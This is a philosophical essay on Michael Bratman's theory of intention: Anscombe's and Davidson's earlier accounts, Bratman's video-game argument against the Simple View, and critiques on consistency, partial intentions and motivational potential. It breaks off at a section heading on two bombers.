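# Bratman's theory of intention and its use in accounts of human control over machines

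## Intention and action before 1984

People use the notion of intention to describe both actions and states of mind. Someone can start a car intentionally, and someone can intend to start a car. The two usually go together, but a person who intends to start the car may find that the battery is flat, or may decide on the way to the garage to take the bus. The American philosopher Michael Bratman opened *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) with this contrast. Since people use one root notion for both, they presumably take the action and the state of mind to have something in common, and Bratman wanted to know what it is.

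Starting a car on purpose is an *intentional action*. *Intending* to start it is the mental state of being settled on doing so, now or later. Both belong to the philosophy of action, which studies how the things people do differ from the things that merely happen to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), ethics also uses these notions in the doctrine of double effect, roughly the principle that a person may sometimes cause, as a side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to intend.

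Before 1984 the two most influential accounts of intention came from Elizabeth Anscombe and the early work of Donald Davidson. Both started from action and expected that intending would be easy to explain once they had understood action. Bratman thought they should have started from intending.

### Anscombe's three uses of "intention"

Much of the modern philosophy of action goes back to *Intention* (1957) by Anscombe, a pupil of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Anscombe began with three familiar uses of the concept. Suppose a woman says on Thursday, "I'm going to drive to the coast on Saturday." She has expressed an intention for the future. On Saturday morning she starts her car, and she does so intentionally. She also starts it with the further intention of driving to the coast. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word has three meanings here, and she took the temptation to say so as a sign of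 how poorly people understand the concept.

*Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* points out that Anscombe began this list with the *expression* of an intention, such as somebody saying "I'm going for a walk". Later philosophers often begin it with "having an intention" instead. Anscombe's choice fits her method. She regarded introspection as useless for explaining what intention is, and asked instead when anyone can state with fair certainty what another person intends. Often they can do so when the other person is already doing it. A passer-by who sees the woman turn the key in the ignition can say, usually correctly, that she intends to start the car. Anscombe therefore took up intentional action first.

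Anscombe defined an action as intentional if a certain sense of "Why?" applies to it, the sense used to ask for a reason for acting. Not every answer to "Why?" gives such a reason. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives a cause. A person can also reject the question, by saying "I did not know I was doing that" or that the movement was involuntary, like the jerk a body sometimes gives on dropping off to sleep. But a person who answers "for no particular reason" accepts the question, so someone who doodles for no particular reason is still doodling intentionally. Anscombe denied that when we call an action intentional, we mention some extra feature that it has at the time.

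One can ask "Why?" again about each answer. In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water, pumps water to fill a house's supply, and fills the supply to poison the people who live there. The answers form an order in which each new one gives an intention with which he is doing the things already described. Suppose instead that the man knows about the poison but says that he doesn't care about it and is only doing his job. Then his answer about the poisoning falls outside the range that Anscombe used to define intentional action, and the series stops before the poisoning. She also discussed the worry that a man might then seem able to determine what he intends just by what he says about it.

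Anscombe used the same order to explain *practical reasoning*, a notion she took from Aristotle. Practical reasoning begins with something a person wants but can't get at once, and it ends in something she can do now. The woman wants to be at the coast, and the coast is an hour away by car, so she starts the car. These steps are the answers to "Why?" in reverse. They don't prove that the woman ought to start the car. They also don't record what went through her head, since hardly anyone rehearses such steps before turning a key, and Anscombe spoke of the "absurdity" of setting them out in full. The questions end when the woman has said what is desirable about the thing she wants, for instance that the sea air is pleasant.

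Anscombe thought her account already covered the remaining use, intention for the future. "I'm going to be sick" is normally a prediction, and "Why?" asks what makes the speaker think so. "I'm going to drive to the coast" expresses an intention because "Why?" here asks for a reason for acting. She also saw no sharp line between "I am doing it" and "I am going to do it" when either is given as an answer to "Why?". If a neighbour asks the woman why she is packing a bag, it hardly matters whether she says "I'm driving to the coast" or "I'm going to drive to the coast". On this view, connecting the three uses does not require positing a separate mental state of intending.

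### Davidson's desire-belief model

In the 1950s, Anscombe and many other philosophers denied that people's reasons cause their actions. Davidson attacked this view in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, he was mainly responsible for overturning the consensus.

The basic unit of Davidson's account is what he called a *primary reason*, which consists of a "pro attitude" toward actions of some kind and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, urges, moral views and passing whims. A driver who turns left at a fork because he wants to get to Katmandu has a pro attitude toward actions that will take him there, and believes that turning left is one of them. On the desire-belief model, he turns left intentionally because this pair of states causes the turn.

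Davidson appealed to causes because, he argued, a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. The driver may also know, and be glad, that the left-hand road passes a friend's house, so he has two reasons to turn left. If he turned only because of Katmandu, something must make that the reason he acted on, and Davidson could find no better account of this "because" than that the reason caused the action.

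For an action to be intentional, the desire and belief must cause it in the right way. Davidson later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he has not let go intentionally. Davidson despaired of stating what the right way is. In *Intention*, a study of how Davidson's views developed, Luca Ferrero doubts that this defeats the account on Davidson's own terms, because Davidson never expected to translate talk of reasons into purely causal talk. The gap is still a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete analysis of intentional action.

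The model is *reductive*, meaning that it explains intention entirely in terms of other things. Davidson held that when James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, there is no item in James's mind that is the intention. In his view, the phrase "the intention with which James went to church" is "syncategorematic", which means that it has a function in a sentence without standing for anything by itself. It describes James's churchgoing more fully by giving the reason for it. The theory's appeal is its economy, since desires and beliefs are needed anyway and it adds no further state of intention or mysterious act of will.

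### One movement under many descriptions

In Davidson's best-known example, a man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler outside that somebody is in. The man does not know the prowler is there. Davidson holds that these are four descriptions of one action, the movement of the man's finger.

The action is intentional under only some of its descriptions. He flipped the switch intentionally, since he wanted to turn on the light and believed that flipping the switch would do it. Neither his desire nor his belief concerned the prowler, so he did not alert the prowler intentionally. Davidson concluded that it is a mistake to sort actions themselves into intentional and unintentional ones, because this single action would then have to be both. Similarly, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius,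 though they are the same man. On this account, an event is a person's action because the person did it intentionally under at least one description.

Joel Feinberg had already used the term *accordion effect* for the way such descriptions stretch, in an essay that Fockner (2013) dates to 1965 in *What is the accordion effect?*. In Feinberg's example, Peter opens a door, which startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. A speaker can say only that Peter opened the door, or can extend the description to say that Peter killed Paul. Feinberg allowed this extension only where the language has a suitable verb, such as "kill" for causing death. Davidson's version is simpler: "an agent causes what his actions cause." Even this version needs care, because if Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones may have caused Clifford's death, but nobody would say that Jones shot him.

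Anscombe's pump and Davidson's switch are similar examples, since in both a small bodily movement can also be described as a much larger action. They differ in how further descriptions are added. In Anscombe's example, each new description answers the question "Why?", so the series ends where the man's reasons end. The accordion effect follows causes instead, so the man who flips the switch also alerts the prowler, whether or not he had any idea the prowler was there. The effect shows how much a person has done, but not how much of it the person did intentionally.

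Davidson's early account also doesn't always settle whether an action is intentional. Ferrero describes an electrician who flips a switch only to test a circuit. She foresees that the bulb will light up the room, and doesn't care. Lighting the room is not part of her reason for flipping the switch, yet it hardly seems unintentional in the way that alerting a prowler she didn't know about would be.

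### Intending now and intending later

Davidson himself gave up part of the model because of a different kind of case. In "Intending", an essay of 1978, he described someone who intends to build a squirrel house but has never deliberated about it and never does anything toward building one. He called this "pure intending". There is no action for a desire and a belief to cause, or for the phrase "with the intention of" to redescribe. He also argued that the same state is present when people do act. Building takes time, and a builder with half the walls up still intends to finish, much as he intended to build before he cut the first plank. Davidson thought it would be astonishing if these were different sorts of state. Looking back, he wrote that of Anscombe's three uses he had found intending to act "the hardest", and that the others had come to seem to depend on it.

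Davidson later identified an intention with an "all-out" judgment, an unconditional verdict that an action is desirable, rather than a judgment that it is desirable in some respect. Ferrero, drawing on Bratman, objects that people also form intentions without reaching such a verdict. For example, a driver may find two roads to the coast equally good and still have to decide on one.

Bratman used the same kind of case against the original desire-belief model. If the driver's desires and beliefs favour both roads equally, they do not seem to explain what changes when she settles on the inland one. Several philosophers, including Robert Audi, had defended the view that intending is some combination of desires and beliefs. The view still has supporters, including Neil Sinhababu, who defends it against Bratman in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*.

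In setting out his alternative, Bratman distinguished two kinds of intention. An intention to start the car later today is *future-directed*, and an intention to start it now is *present-directed*. Alfred Mele calls these *distal* and *proximal* intentions, and his *Springs of Action* (1992) has a chapter on the part proximal intentions play in carrying out action. A distal intention normally becomes a proximal one when its time comes. The boundary is not quite sharp, because starting a car takes a few seconds, so even the proximal intention extends slightly into the future. Anscombe's woman expresses a distal intention on Thursday. Proximal intentions have no separate place among Anscombe's three uses, because she treats both acting intentionally and acting with a further intention as ways of describing what a person is doing.

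Bratman held that a theory of intention should begin with distal intentions, which concern future action, and he noted that this broke with a tradition going back to Anscombe. Part of his argument drew on ordinary speech. A driver who is turning the key would more naturally say "I'm starting the car" than "I intend to start the car". Bratman concluded that proximal intentions, which concern present action, are a poor starting point for understanding what an intention is, but he did not conclude that they don't exist.

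In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman explained more fully the danger of starting with the intention involved in present action. A philosopher who starts with a man raising his arm to hail a cab may conclude that the man's intention is only the right link between his desire for a cab, his belief that raising his arm will get him one, and the movement. The philosopher will then naturally try to explain the man's intention to fly home on Sunday in the same way. Bratman proposed to ask first what the intention about Sunday does for the man. It spares him from having to work everything out at the last minute, when he has little time to deliberate, and it lets him and his wife arrange their weekend around his return. Intentions do this as parts of larger plans, and Bratman claimed that ordinary desires and beliefs do not. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had used the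 term "bare intention" for intending a future act without yet doing anything about it. Bratman complained that the label hides the plan to which such an intention usually belongs.

Anscombe's approach has since gained new defenders, including Michael Thompson, who think that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. Ordinary English usage gives some support for this view, since people say "I'm visiting the zoo next Thursday" before they have taken any steps. But some intentions require no steps. A person can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, and saying that the blinking is already under way is strained. Conditional intentions are even harder for the view to explain, because someone who intends to read tonight if there is nothing on the radio is not obviously in the middle of doing anything. These cases favour Bratman's treatment of intending as a state of mind,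 though they don't show that he was right about what kind of state it is.

If intending is treated as a state in its own right, its relation to intentional action needs a new explanation. The most natural one is that a person who starts a car intentionally must intend to start it. Bratman named this claim the Simple View and set out to refute it.

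## 1984: acting intentionally without intending that very act

### The Simple View and a more general one

Bratman himself set out an easy argument for the Simple View, which holds that whatever someone does intentionally is among the things she intends at the time she acts. A woman who is intentionally starting her car surely intends to do something, and since starting the car is what she is doing intentionally, it seems to be among the things she intends. The view does not require her to have formed the intention in advance, or to go through a separate mental event of intending for each thing she does.

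Bratman thought common sense leans toward the Simple View and that many moral philosophers assume it. He listed Bruce Aune and John Searle among those who accept an equivalent view. He also agreed with the Simple View in not reducing intentions to desires and beliefs.

The Simple View is one version of what Bratman called the Single Phenomenon View. On this view, intending to act and acting intentionally both involve some common state, and an action is intentional because of its relation to that state. Jeff Speaks (2004), in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, described the Simple View as the Single Phenomenon View plus the claim that the common state is an intention to do that very thing. Bratman kept the Single Phenomenon View but dropped the added claim. He held that someone who acts intentionally intends something, but may intentionally do things she does not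 intend in carrying out that intention. He called the range of such possible actions the intention's motivational potential.

A philosopher can also accept the Single Phenomenon View but deny that the common state is intention. Paul Grice held, in effect, that to intend to do A is to will that one does A and to believe that one will do A as a result. People also will what they do intentionally, so on Grice's account the common state is willing. Bratman objected to the belief condition.

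Bratman was less sure that the Single Phenomenon View covers everything people do intentionally. If somebody unexpectedly throws a woman a ball and she reaches up and catches it, she catches it intentionally, whereas blinking at it would be a mere reflex. But perhaps she has no intention to do anything. Bratman left the question open and allowed that his view might hold only for the central cases. A later paper, *Disjunctivism about Intending*, rejects the common state altogether. It argues that acting with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or failing at it in a certain way, and that the two share no state of intention.

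### Why intentions have to fit together

Bratman's case against the Simple View begins with the purpose of distal intentions. Being able to settle on a plan in advance helps people with very different goals, and Bratman called it "a kind of universal means". But a plan coordinates a person's activities well only if she could carry out all of it in a world where her beliefs are true.

He distinguished two standards of consistency. A person's intentions are *weakly consistent* if she could combine them all into one plan that does not contradict itself. They are *strongly consistent* if she could also carry out that whole plan while her beliefs are true. Suppose the woman who means to drive to the coast on Saturday intends to be there by noon, and also intends to see a neighbour at home at half past eleven. These intentions are weakly consistent because they do not contradict each other, but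 they are not strongly consistent because she believes that the coast is an hour away.

Bratman argued that rationality requires strong consistency, other things being equal, because people form distal intentions largely to coordinate what they do, and intentions that conflict with one another or with the person's beliefs do this poorly. Ordinary desires don't have to meet this requirement. Bratman could want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today, knowing he had time for only one, without being irrational. But if he intended to do both, he would be open to criticism.

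The argument also depends on the fact that an intention can fail. Someone who tries to hit a target and misses may have had the same intention as if she had hit it.

### Three video games

Bratman developed the argument through three cases, which he adapted from an example of Robert Audi's. In the first, a player has to guide a missile into a target on a screen. She is good at such games, but this one is hard and she doubts that she will succeed. She hits the target in just the way she was trying to, through skill more than luck. Bratman assumed that she hits it intentionally, despite her doubts. The Simple View then implies that she intended to hit it. This causes no trouble in this case, because doubting that she will succeed is compatible with success, so her intention meets the requirement of strong consistency.

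The second case adds another game of the same kind. The player is ambidextrous and plays both at once, one with each hand. She misses target 2 but hits target 1, again through skill. She hits target 1 intentionally, even though she failed to hit target 2, so on the Simple View she intended to hit target 1. She was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same low confidence, so she must have intended to hit that one too. This is not yet a problem for the Simple View, since as far as she knows she could hit both.

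In Bratman's third case, the two games are linked, and the player knows it. Hitting either target earns a reward, but she cannot hit both, and if she is about to hit both at the same moment, the machines shut down. She decides that the better chance of hitting one target is worth the risk of a shutdown, so she plays both games as before. She hits target 1.

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
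2. If the Simple View is true, she therefore intends to hit target 1.
3. She stands in the same relation to both targets, so if she intends to hit target 1 she also intends to hit target 2.
4. She knows that she cannot hit both, so these two intentions would not be strongly consistent, and she would be irrational to have them.
5. She is not irrational, because giving each game a try is a sensible strategy.
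6. So she does not have both intentions, and given the symmetry she has neither. She hits target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it, and the Simple View is false.

Bratman supported the fifth step only by saying that the strategy seems perfectly reasonable. An example with invented numbers shows why it can be. Suppose the player has a chance p of hitting each target, independently of the other, and playing with both hands does not make her any worse with either. Suppose also, more harshly than in Bratman's case, that she wins nothing whenever both shots would have gone in. If she plays one game, her chance of winning is p. If she plays both, she wins when exactly one shot would go in, which has a chance of p(1−p) for each target, or 2p(1−p) in total. At p = 0.3, her chance of winning is 0.42 with both games and 0.30 with one.

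Playing both games is better whenever 2p(1−p) is greater than p, which is true for every p above zero and below one half. The advantage is largest at p = 0.25, where the second game raises her chance from 0.25 to 0.375. Above one half she does better to play only one game, because playing the second would too often spoil a shot that would otherwise have gone in.

Some later versions of the case use a more lenient rule. In Carlos Núñez's *An alternative norm of intention consistency* (2020), the first hit ends the game. The player wins unless she misses both targets, so her chance of winning is 1−(1−p)². Under this rule, playing a second game always helps if it has no added downside. Bratman's machines shut down only when both targets are about to be hit at once, so her chance in his case lies between her chances under the two rules.

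| Chance of hitting each target | One game | Both games, nothing won if both would be hit | Both games, first hit wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

So a player who thinks the games are hard has good reason to try for both targets, even though she could not sensibly plan to hit both.

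### Why Bratman did not appeal to belief

A shorter argument against the Simple View already existed. Grice and Gilbert Harman held that a person who intends to do something must believe that she will do it. One reason is that "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go" sounds odd. Another is that when people reason, they treat their intentions as settled facts about the future. If intending requires this belief, the Simple View fails whenever someone does something intentionally while doubting that she is doing it. Davidson had described such a case, in which a man presses hard to make ten carbon copies at once but doubts that he is getting through to the last sheet. If he does make ten copies, by skill and in the way he was trying to, he seems to make them intentionally.

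Bratman accepted the point about the carbon copies but doubted that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. He imagined planning to stop at a bookstore on his way home while knowing that, once on his bicycle, he tends to go into "automatic pilot". He plans to stop without believing either that he will or that he won't. A defender of the Simple View could use such a case to reverse the shorter argument, claiming that the man making carbon copies does intend to make ten and that intending therefore does not require believing.

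Strong consistency is a weaker requirement than the belief requirement. The forgetful cyclist satisfies it as long as he has no belief that rules out his stopping. Even if the cyclist were convinced that he would forget, Bratman could allow that he still intended to stop, and would only have to add that the combination was irrational, other things being equal. Bratman also thought strong consistency was harder to give up than the belief requirement, because it follows from the role intentions play in plans.

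Bratman considered a weaker version of Grice's account, in which a person who intends to do A must believe only that she is more likely than not to do it. He objected that if it is rational to intend A and rational to intend B, it should not be irrational to intend both, since intentions have to combine into larger plans. Beliefs about what is likely do not combine in this way. If A and B are independent and each has a chance of 0.6, the chance of doing both is only 0.36.

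In *Velleman on Intention*, a set of lecture notes, Richard Holton (2009) doubted that Bratman, having rejected the belief requirement, could explain how intentions help people coordinate or why they have to be consistent. If intentions involve beliefs, they ought to be consistent because beliefs ought to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers often see it as an advantage of belief accounts that they explain a consistency requirement with no exceptions. Bratman's practical explanation supports only a requirement that holds other things being equal, and several of his critics have made use of that qualification.

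### The objections Bratman answered

A defender of the Simple View might say that only distal intentions have to be strongly consistent. The player's intentions are proximal, since they concern what she is doing now, so perhaps she can intend to hit both targets without fault. Bratman replied that proximal intentions are often parts of plans too. The player may have begun her day intending to play these games at a certain hour and arranged other things around them. When that hour comes, her intentions become proximal but remain parts of the same plan. Bratman also found it implausible that proximal intentions should be exempt from a demand that applies to all other intentions. Beliefs about the present, by comparison, have to be as consistent as beliefs about the future.

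A more serious objection accepts the demand but allows good reasons to outweigh it. Going after both targets improves the player's chance of a reward, and this might justify her in having clashing intentions. Bratman answered that *trying* to hit each target improves her chance. She can intend to try for target 1 and to try for target 2, and these intentions are strongly consistent because she can make both attempts. She gains nothing by also intending to hit each one. He admitted that some people might be unable to try properly without intending to succeed, but he saw no need to suppose that his player is one of them.

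The last objection is that she may intentionally hit *one of the two targets* without intentionally hitting target 1 in particular. The Simple View would then require only an intention to hit one of the two, which is consistent. Bratman agreed that this description fits some similar cases. Someone may shoot at a single target without knowing whether it is number 1 or number 2, because the labels are on the back. Someone with one gun and little skill may fire toward two targets that stand close together. Or the machine may show the player that she has hit a target but not which one.

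The linked games are different, because the player can see both targets and makes a separate attempt on each. She wants to hit target 1, and what she sees of that target, not of target 2, guides her left hand. She hits it by skill, in the way she was trying to, and stops because she sees that she has hit that target. Bratman thought it too weak to say only that she intentionally hit one of the two. This reply looks sound, because she would have to mention target 1 to explain why her left hand was moving as it was.

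### Can someone try for a target without intending to hit it?

Bratman's answer to the second objection assumes that someone can try to do something without intending to do it, and later philosophers have challenged this assumption most strongly. Speaks observed that anyone who thinks that doing A intentionally requires intending to do A will probably think that trying to do A requires it too. Such a person will not be satisfied by the reply that the player merely tries. Núñez reported two further arguments that the player can have both intentions. Some philosophers hold that to intend something is just to have it as a settled goal, and the player plainly has both targets as goals. Others argue that if she would be rational in hitting either target intentionally, and doing so involves intending to hit it, then she can rationally intend to hit each.

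In his 1987 book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman described the player's attitude more fully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he conceded that she aims her missile "with the intention" of hitting target 1, but he found the phrase ambiguous. It can mean that she intends to hit the target, or only that she *endeavours* to hit it, meaning that a "guiding desire" to hit it steers what she does. Hugh McCann objected in 1991 that there were now too many states resembling intention, and that Bratman had separated uses of the word that a theory of intention should unify. Those on McCann's side offer a simpler account, which identifies intention with the guiding desire, so that the player intends to hit both targets, and treats strong consistency as a demand that good reasons can outweigh.

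McCann's complaint has some force, given that Bratman had set out to explain what intentions and intentional actions have in common. But Bratman had already given his reason for the extra distinction in 1984. A state counts as an intention to hit target 1 partly because of its effect on the person's other intentions. If the player had settled on hitting target 1, she would rule out anything incompatible with hitting it, and should not aim at target 2. Bratman also pointed out that people usually revise one of their intentions when they notice a conflict. The woman who has promised to see her neighbour at half past eleven and to be at the coast by noon will ring one of the people waiting for her. The player notices that she cannot hit both targets but feels no pressure to change anything, so if her attitudes to the targets are intentions, they are unusual ones.

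The dispute is partly about which state should be called "intention". Both sides agree that the player is pursuing both targets, and both can agree that she must not plan her afternoon on the assumption that she will hit both. They disagree about whether the same kind of state is involved in both pursuing and planning. Ordinary talk doesn't settle this, since people say both "she meant to hit it" and "she never planned on hitting it" about the same lucky hit.

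### Partial intentions

Holton proposed a third description, on which the player *partially* intends to hit each target. The idea is modelled on belief, which people can hold with more or less confidence. Someone who thinks there is a 45 per cent chance of rain and a 55 per cent chance of no rain partially believes two things that cannot both be true, and nobody thinks her irrational. Holton argued in 2008 that intentions can be partial too, and that we should not hold partial intentions to a stricter standard of consistency than partial beliefs.

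In *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, Avery Archer describes Holton's main example. A man has badly overdue library books and must return or renew them by the end of the day. He could drop them off on his way home from a seminar, but he may be so full of ideas that he cycles straight past the library. He could renew them online, but he would need his laptop, and the password is somewhere on his desk at home. So he takes both the books and the laptop to the seminar. Having both plans seems sensible, even though he can carry out only one. It would be irrational to keep both plans but leave the books or the laptop behind.

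An account of the case has to explain both of these facts. If the man fully intends to return the books and fully intends to renew them, he must pack both things, but his intentions are inconsistent. If he has the single intention to return *or* renew the books, he is consistent, but he need not pack both, because either would be enough. Holton answered that the man partially intends each. He defines an intention as partial if the person has at least one alternative intention that serves the same end. A defender of the Simple View could say that the player in the linked games partially intends to hit each target as a way to the reward, so when she hits target 1 she does something she partially intended.

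Archer doubted that Holton had explained what a partial intention is. The definition refers only to the person's other intentions, so it identifies when partial intentions are supposed to occur without describing the state itself. The comparison with belief is also weak. Someone can be less than certain of getting a promotion without having a separate attitude toward not getting it, whereas Holton's partial intentions always come at least in pairs. Archer also had misgivings about exempting partial intentions from consistency while still requiring people to take the means necessary to carry them out, and suspected that either both requirements apply or neither does.

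Archer's alternative is that the man intends to *try* to return the books and intends to *try* to renew them. The two attempts are compatible, and each requires having the right thing in his bag, so he has to pack both. This is Bratman's own answer to the linked games, applied to a case he had not discussed. Archer's example also helps Bratman in another way. Bratman had left open exactly what his player intends, and one option he mentioned was simply to hit one of the two targets. That intention would not require her to pick up the second set of controls, just as an intention to return or renew the books does not require the man to carry both things, whereas intentions to try for each target would require her to pick up the second set.

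### Exceptions to consistency

Other critics have questioned the demand for strong consistency rather than the player's state of mind. Steven Sverdlik believed that the Simple View was false but denied that Bratman had shown it. In *Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'* (1996), he argued that a special sort of example casts doubt on the principle of consistency that Bratman and many others use. He also noted that Bratman had called the requirement "defeasible" in "special circumstances" without specifying them. This complaint is fair because, without some account of the exceptions, a defender of the Simple View can propose the linked games as one of them.

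There is independent evidence that strong consistency has exceptions. A historian may believe every claim in her long book and still write in the preface that at least one of them must be wrong. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she seems rational. Speaks asked why Bratman's player should not be excused in the same way. Simon Goldstein (2016), in *A preface paradox for intention*, argued that the historian's problem has a counterpart for intentions. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a woman intends to do twenty things this month and has an independent 95 per cent chance of managing each. Her chance of managing all twenty is about 36 per cent. She may reasonably believe that she will fail at something, but if that belief is true, she cannot carry out her whole plan. Applied strictly, strong consistency would make almost anyone with a long list of intentions and a realistic view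 of her chances irrational.

The long list shows that strong consistency must have exceptions, but it supports the Simple View less than it may seem to, because no two items on the list conflict. The woman can keep planning around each of them and has no reason to drop any particular one. The player, by contrast, knows which two outcomes exclude each other. Her case is much closer to that of the woman who has promised to be in two places on Saturday morning, and conflicts of that kind are why consistency matters for planning.

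Núñez gave a more precise account of why the player is not irrational. He started from a similar refinement that philosophers had made to the rule that people must intend the means to their ends. In John Broome's example, a traveller intends to fly to Venice and must wake at six to catch the plane. A neighbour's donkey wakes her at six every day, so she need not *intend* to wake then. The rule should therefore cover only the means she believes she has to intend. Núñez changed the consistency requirement in the same way. On his norm, a person who intends one thing must not also intend another if she believes that *intending* the second would prevent the first. The player believes that hitting target 2 would stop her from hitting target 1, but not that intending to hit target 2 would, because she may well miss. If target 2 were so easy that she would be sure to hit it once she intended to,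 intending to hit both would be self-defeating, and the norm would forbid it.

Núñez claimed only that philosophers who let the player intend both targets could still accept his norm, not that it should replace the stronger one. On its own, his norm seems too weak for planning. Suppose the forgetful cyclist intends to stop at the bookstore and also intends to be home by five, knowing that he has no time for both. He doubts that intending to stop will get him to stop, so he does not believe that this intention would make him late. Núñez's norm therefore permits both intentions. But the cyclist has no coherent plan for his ride home, and his family cannot tell from his intentions when to expect him. Bratman's stronger demand explains what is wrong with holding both intentions.

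Ezio Di Nucci has been the most persistent defender of Bratman's example. In "Simply, false" (2009) he argued that objections by McCann, J. L. A. Garcia, Sverdlik, Rowland Stout and Frederick Adams all fail, and he returned to the matter in *Rational constraints and the Simple View* (2010). He also argued from routine actions such as changing gear while driving, which people seem to do intentionally without any particular intention to do them. McCann replied that it is not at all obvious that the driver lacks the intention. He added that drivers don't believe they are unable to change gear, so such cases have nothing to do with consistency, and Di Nucci granted this. The cases may still count against the Simple View in their own right. In *Mindlessness* (2013), Di Nucci argued that habitual and skilled behaviour is mostly fully intentional, although people do much of it without thinking.

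If intentions are the states around which people plan, Bratman's argument succeeds, because the player cannot plan on hitting both targets and yet hits one of them intentionally. A philosopher who thinks of intentions as goals can keep the Simple View, but then needs some other state to explain why people can rely on what they and others have settled on doing. The linked games alone don't show which conception is right. Later in the same paper, Bratman gives cases against the Simple View that don't depend on strong consistency, in which people knowingly bring something about in the course of doing what they intend, without taking any steps to make it happen. Speaks found these cases more convincing.

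## 1984 to 1987: foreseen results and responsibility

After rejecting the Simple View, Bratman still had to explain what makes an action intentional when the person does not intend that very action. The Simple View shares with many theories of the will an assumption he called "tight fit". On this assumption, if a special attitude lies behind a person's intentionally starting a car, it must be an attitude in favour of starting the car in particular. Bratman gave up this assumption and held that the facts that determine what a person intends do not completely coincide with those that determine what she does intentionally.

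### Motivational potential

Bratman uses the notion of *motivational potential* to describe this looser fit. An action A is in the motivational potential of a person's intention to do B if, given her desires and beliefs, she could do A intentionally in the course of carrying out that intention. An action she intends can meet this definition, but so can one she does not intend, such as hitting target 1 in the linked games.

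The definition doesn't explain why hitting target 1 is intentional, because it already contains the words "do A intentionally". Bratman admitted this and called the notion a "theoretical placeholder". He expected a full theory to replace it with a set of conditions, each of them enough to make an action intentional. The video games suggested one such set to him. Roughly, a person does A intentionally if:

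1. she wants to do A, and for that reason intends to try to do it;
2. she does A in the course of carrying out that intention;
3. she does A in the way she was trying to do it; and
4. her relevant skills account, in an appropriate way, for her meeting conditions 2 and 3.

The player meets all four conditions when she steers the missile into target 1. If she had lost control of it and a fault in the machine had sent it into the target, she would have failed the third. None of the conditions requires her to intend to hit the target. The words "in an appropriate way" leave open much the same problem that Davidson raised with his climber, whose desire and belief unnerved him and so loosened his grip. Bratman did not claim to have worked out the details.

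Speaks discussed another worry about accounts of this kind, drawn from George Wilson and Carl Ginet. Suppose someone intends to phone a friend, and the phone in her pocket happens to dial the friend's number. She does not seem to have carried out her intention. Perhaps, then, intending to do something always means intending to do it intentionally. If so, an account that uses intention to explain intentional action is circular. Speaks thought each step was open to question. For example, someone who has bet that he can do something unintentionally may intend to do it without intending to do it intentionally.

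### Why intention is not willing plus something else

A person who starts a car on purpose seems committed to starting it, beyond merely wanting to. Some philosophers call this commitment *willing*, or *volition*. Bratman left open whether every intentional action involves such a state. The linked games don't rule it out, because the player can will to hit each target without being irrational. But if willing to hit a target were the same as a proximal intention to hit it, she would have two clashing intentions, and the Simple View would be reinstated.

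Intention might instead combine willing with a belief that one will succeed, as Grice held. The forgetful cyclist counts against that belief condition. Weakening it to a belief that success is more likely than not fails too, because each part of a plan can be likely to succeed when the whole plan is not. Two independent acts that each have a 70 per cent chance of success have only a 49 per cent chance of both succeeding. If a plan has ten independent parts that are equally likely to succeed, each needs a chance above about 93 per cent for the whole plan to be more likely than not to succeed.

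The other way to construct intention out of volition is to leave out belief and add a disposition to keep this particular volition consistent with one's other plans. But this doesn't explain why a person should treat some of her volitions this way and not others, such as the player's. The added condition is therefore either too demanding, as belief is, or arbitrary. Bratman avoided this dilemma by not constructing intention out of volition. On his account every intention has to meet the demand for consistency, so he doesn't need to explain why only some do. Grice and Harman, however, could reject the claim that requiring belief is too demanding by denying that the cyclist intends to stop.

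### Worn sneakers and a jump shot

The video games show a gap between what people intend and what they do intentionally, but only in a rather contrived situation. Bratman then argued that the gap is common.

Bratman described a runner who intends to run a marathon and believes that she will wear down her sneakers in the process. She also intends to reach the track by nine, as a means to running the race. She therefore works out how to get there, and her beliefs about where the track is later guide her movements. She does not work out how to wear down her sneakers, or adjust her running to make sure that it happens. Bratman concluded that she does not intend to wear them down.

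Yet the runner may wear down her sneakers intentionally. Bratman thought this was clearest if she consciously notes the wear while running and it matters to her, perhaps because the sneakers are a family heirloom. He credited this refinement to Allan Gibbard. Neither fact seems to change what she intends. Bratman also cautioned that paying attention to a result does not prove that she intends it. A runner might watch her sneakers because she uses them to measure distance.

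An older and simpler view would also explain the runner's case. Jeremy Bentham distinguished results a person intends directly from those he intends only "obliquely", and Hector-Neri Castañeda held that someone can bring about a result intentionally if she intends something she expects to cause it. Bratman objected that this does not explain the linked games, where the player intentionally hits a target without expecting to.

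His second case is a basketball player who shoots a jump shot, knowing that it requires stopping on his left foot. The stop is part of the shot itself, rather than a side effect or a prior step, and Bratman called it a "necessary constitutive means". A skilled player plans at a level of detail that suits his skills, so he may intend to shoot, score and then steal the next pass without intending each movement of his feet. But if he has recently injured his left foot and notices that he is stopping on it, he seems to stop on it intentionally.

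The jump shot is a less convincing example than the sneakers. The runner would have run just as well if her sneakers had shown no wear, but the player's shot depends on the stop. If his foot began to slip, he would try to correct it, and a player nursing an injury presumably takes care over how he lands. This looks much like the guidance an intention provides. McCann's reply about changing gear also applies, since it is not obvious that a skilled person lacks an intention to do something merely because he need not think about doing it.

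### Two bombers

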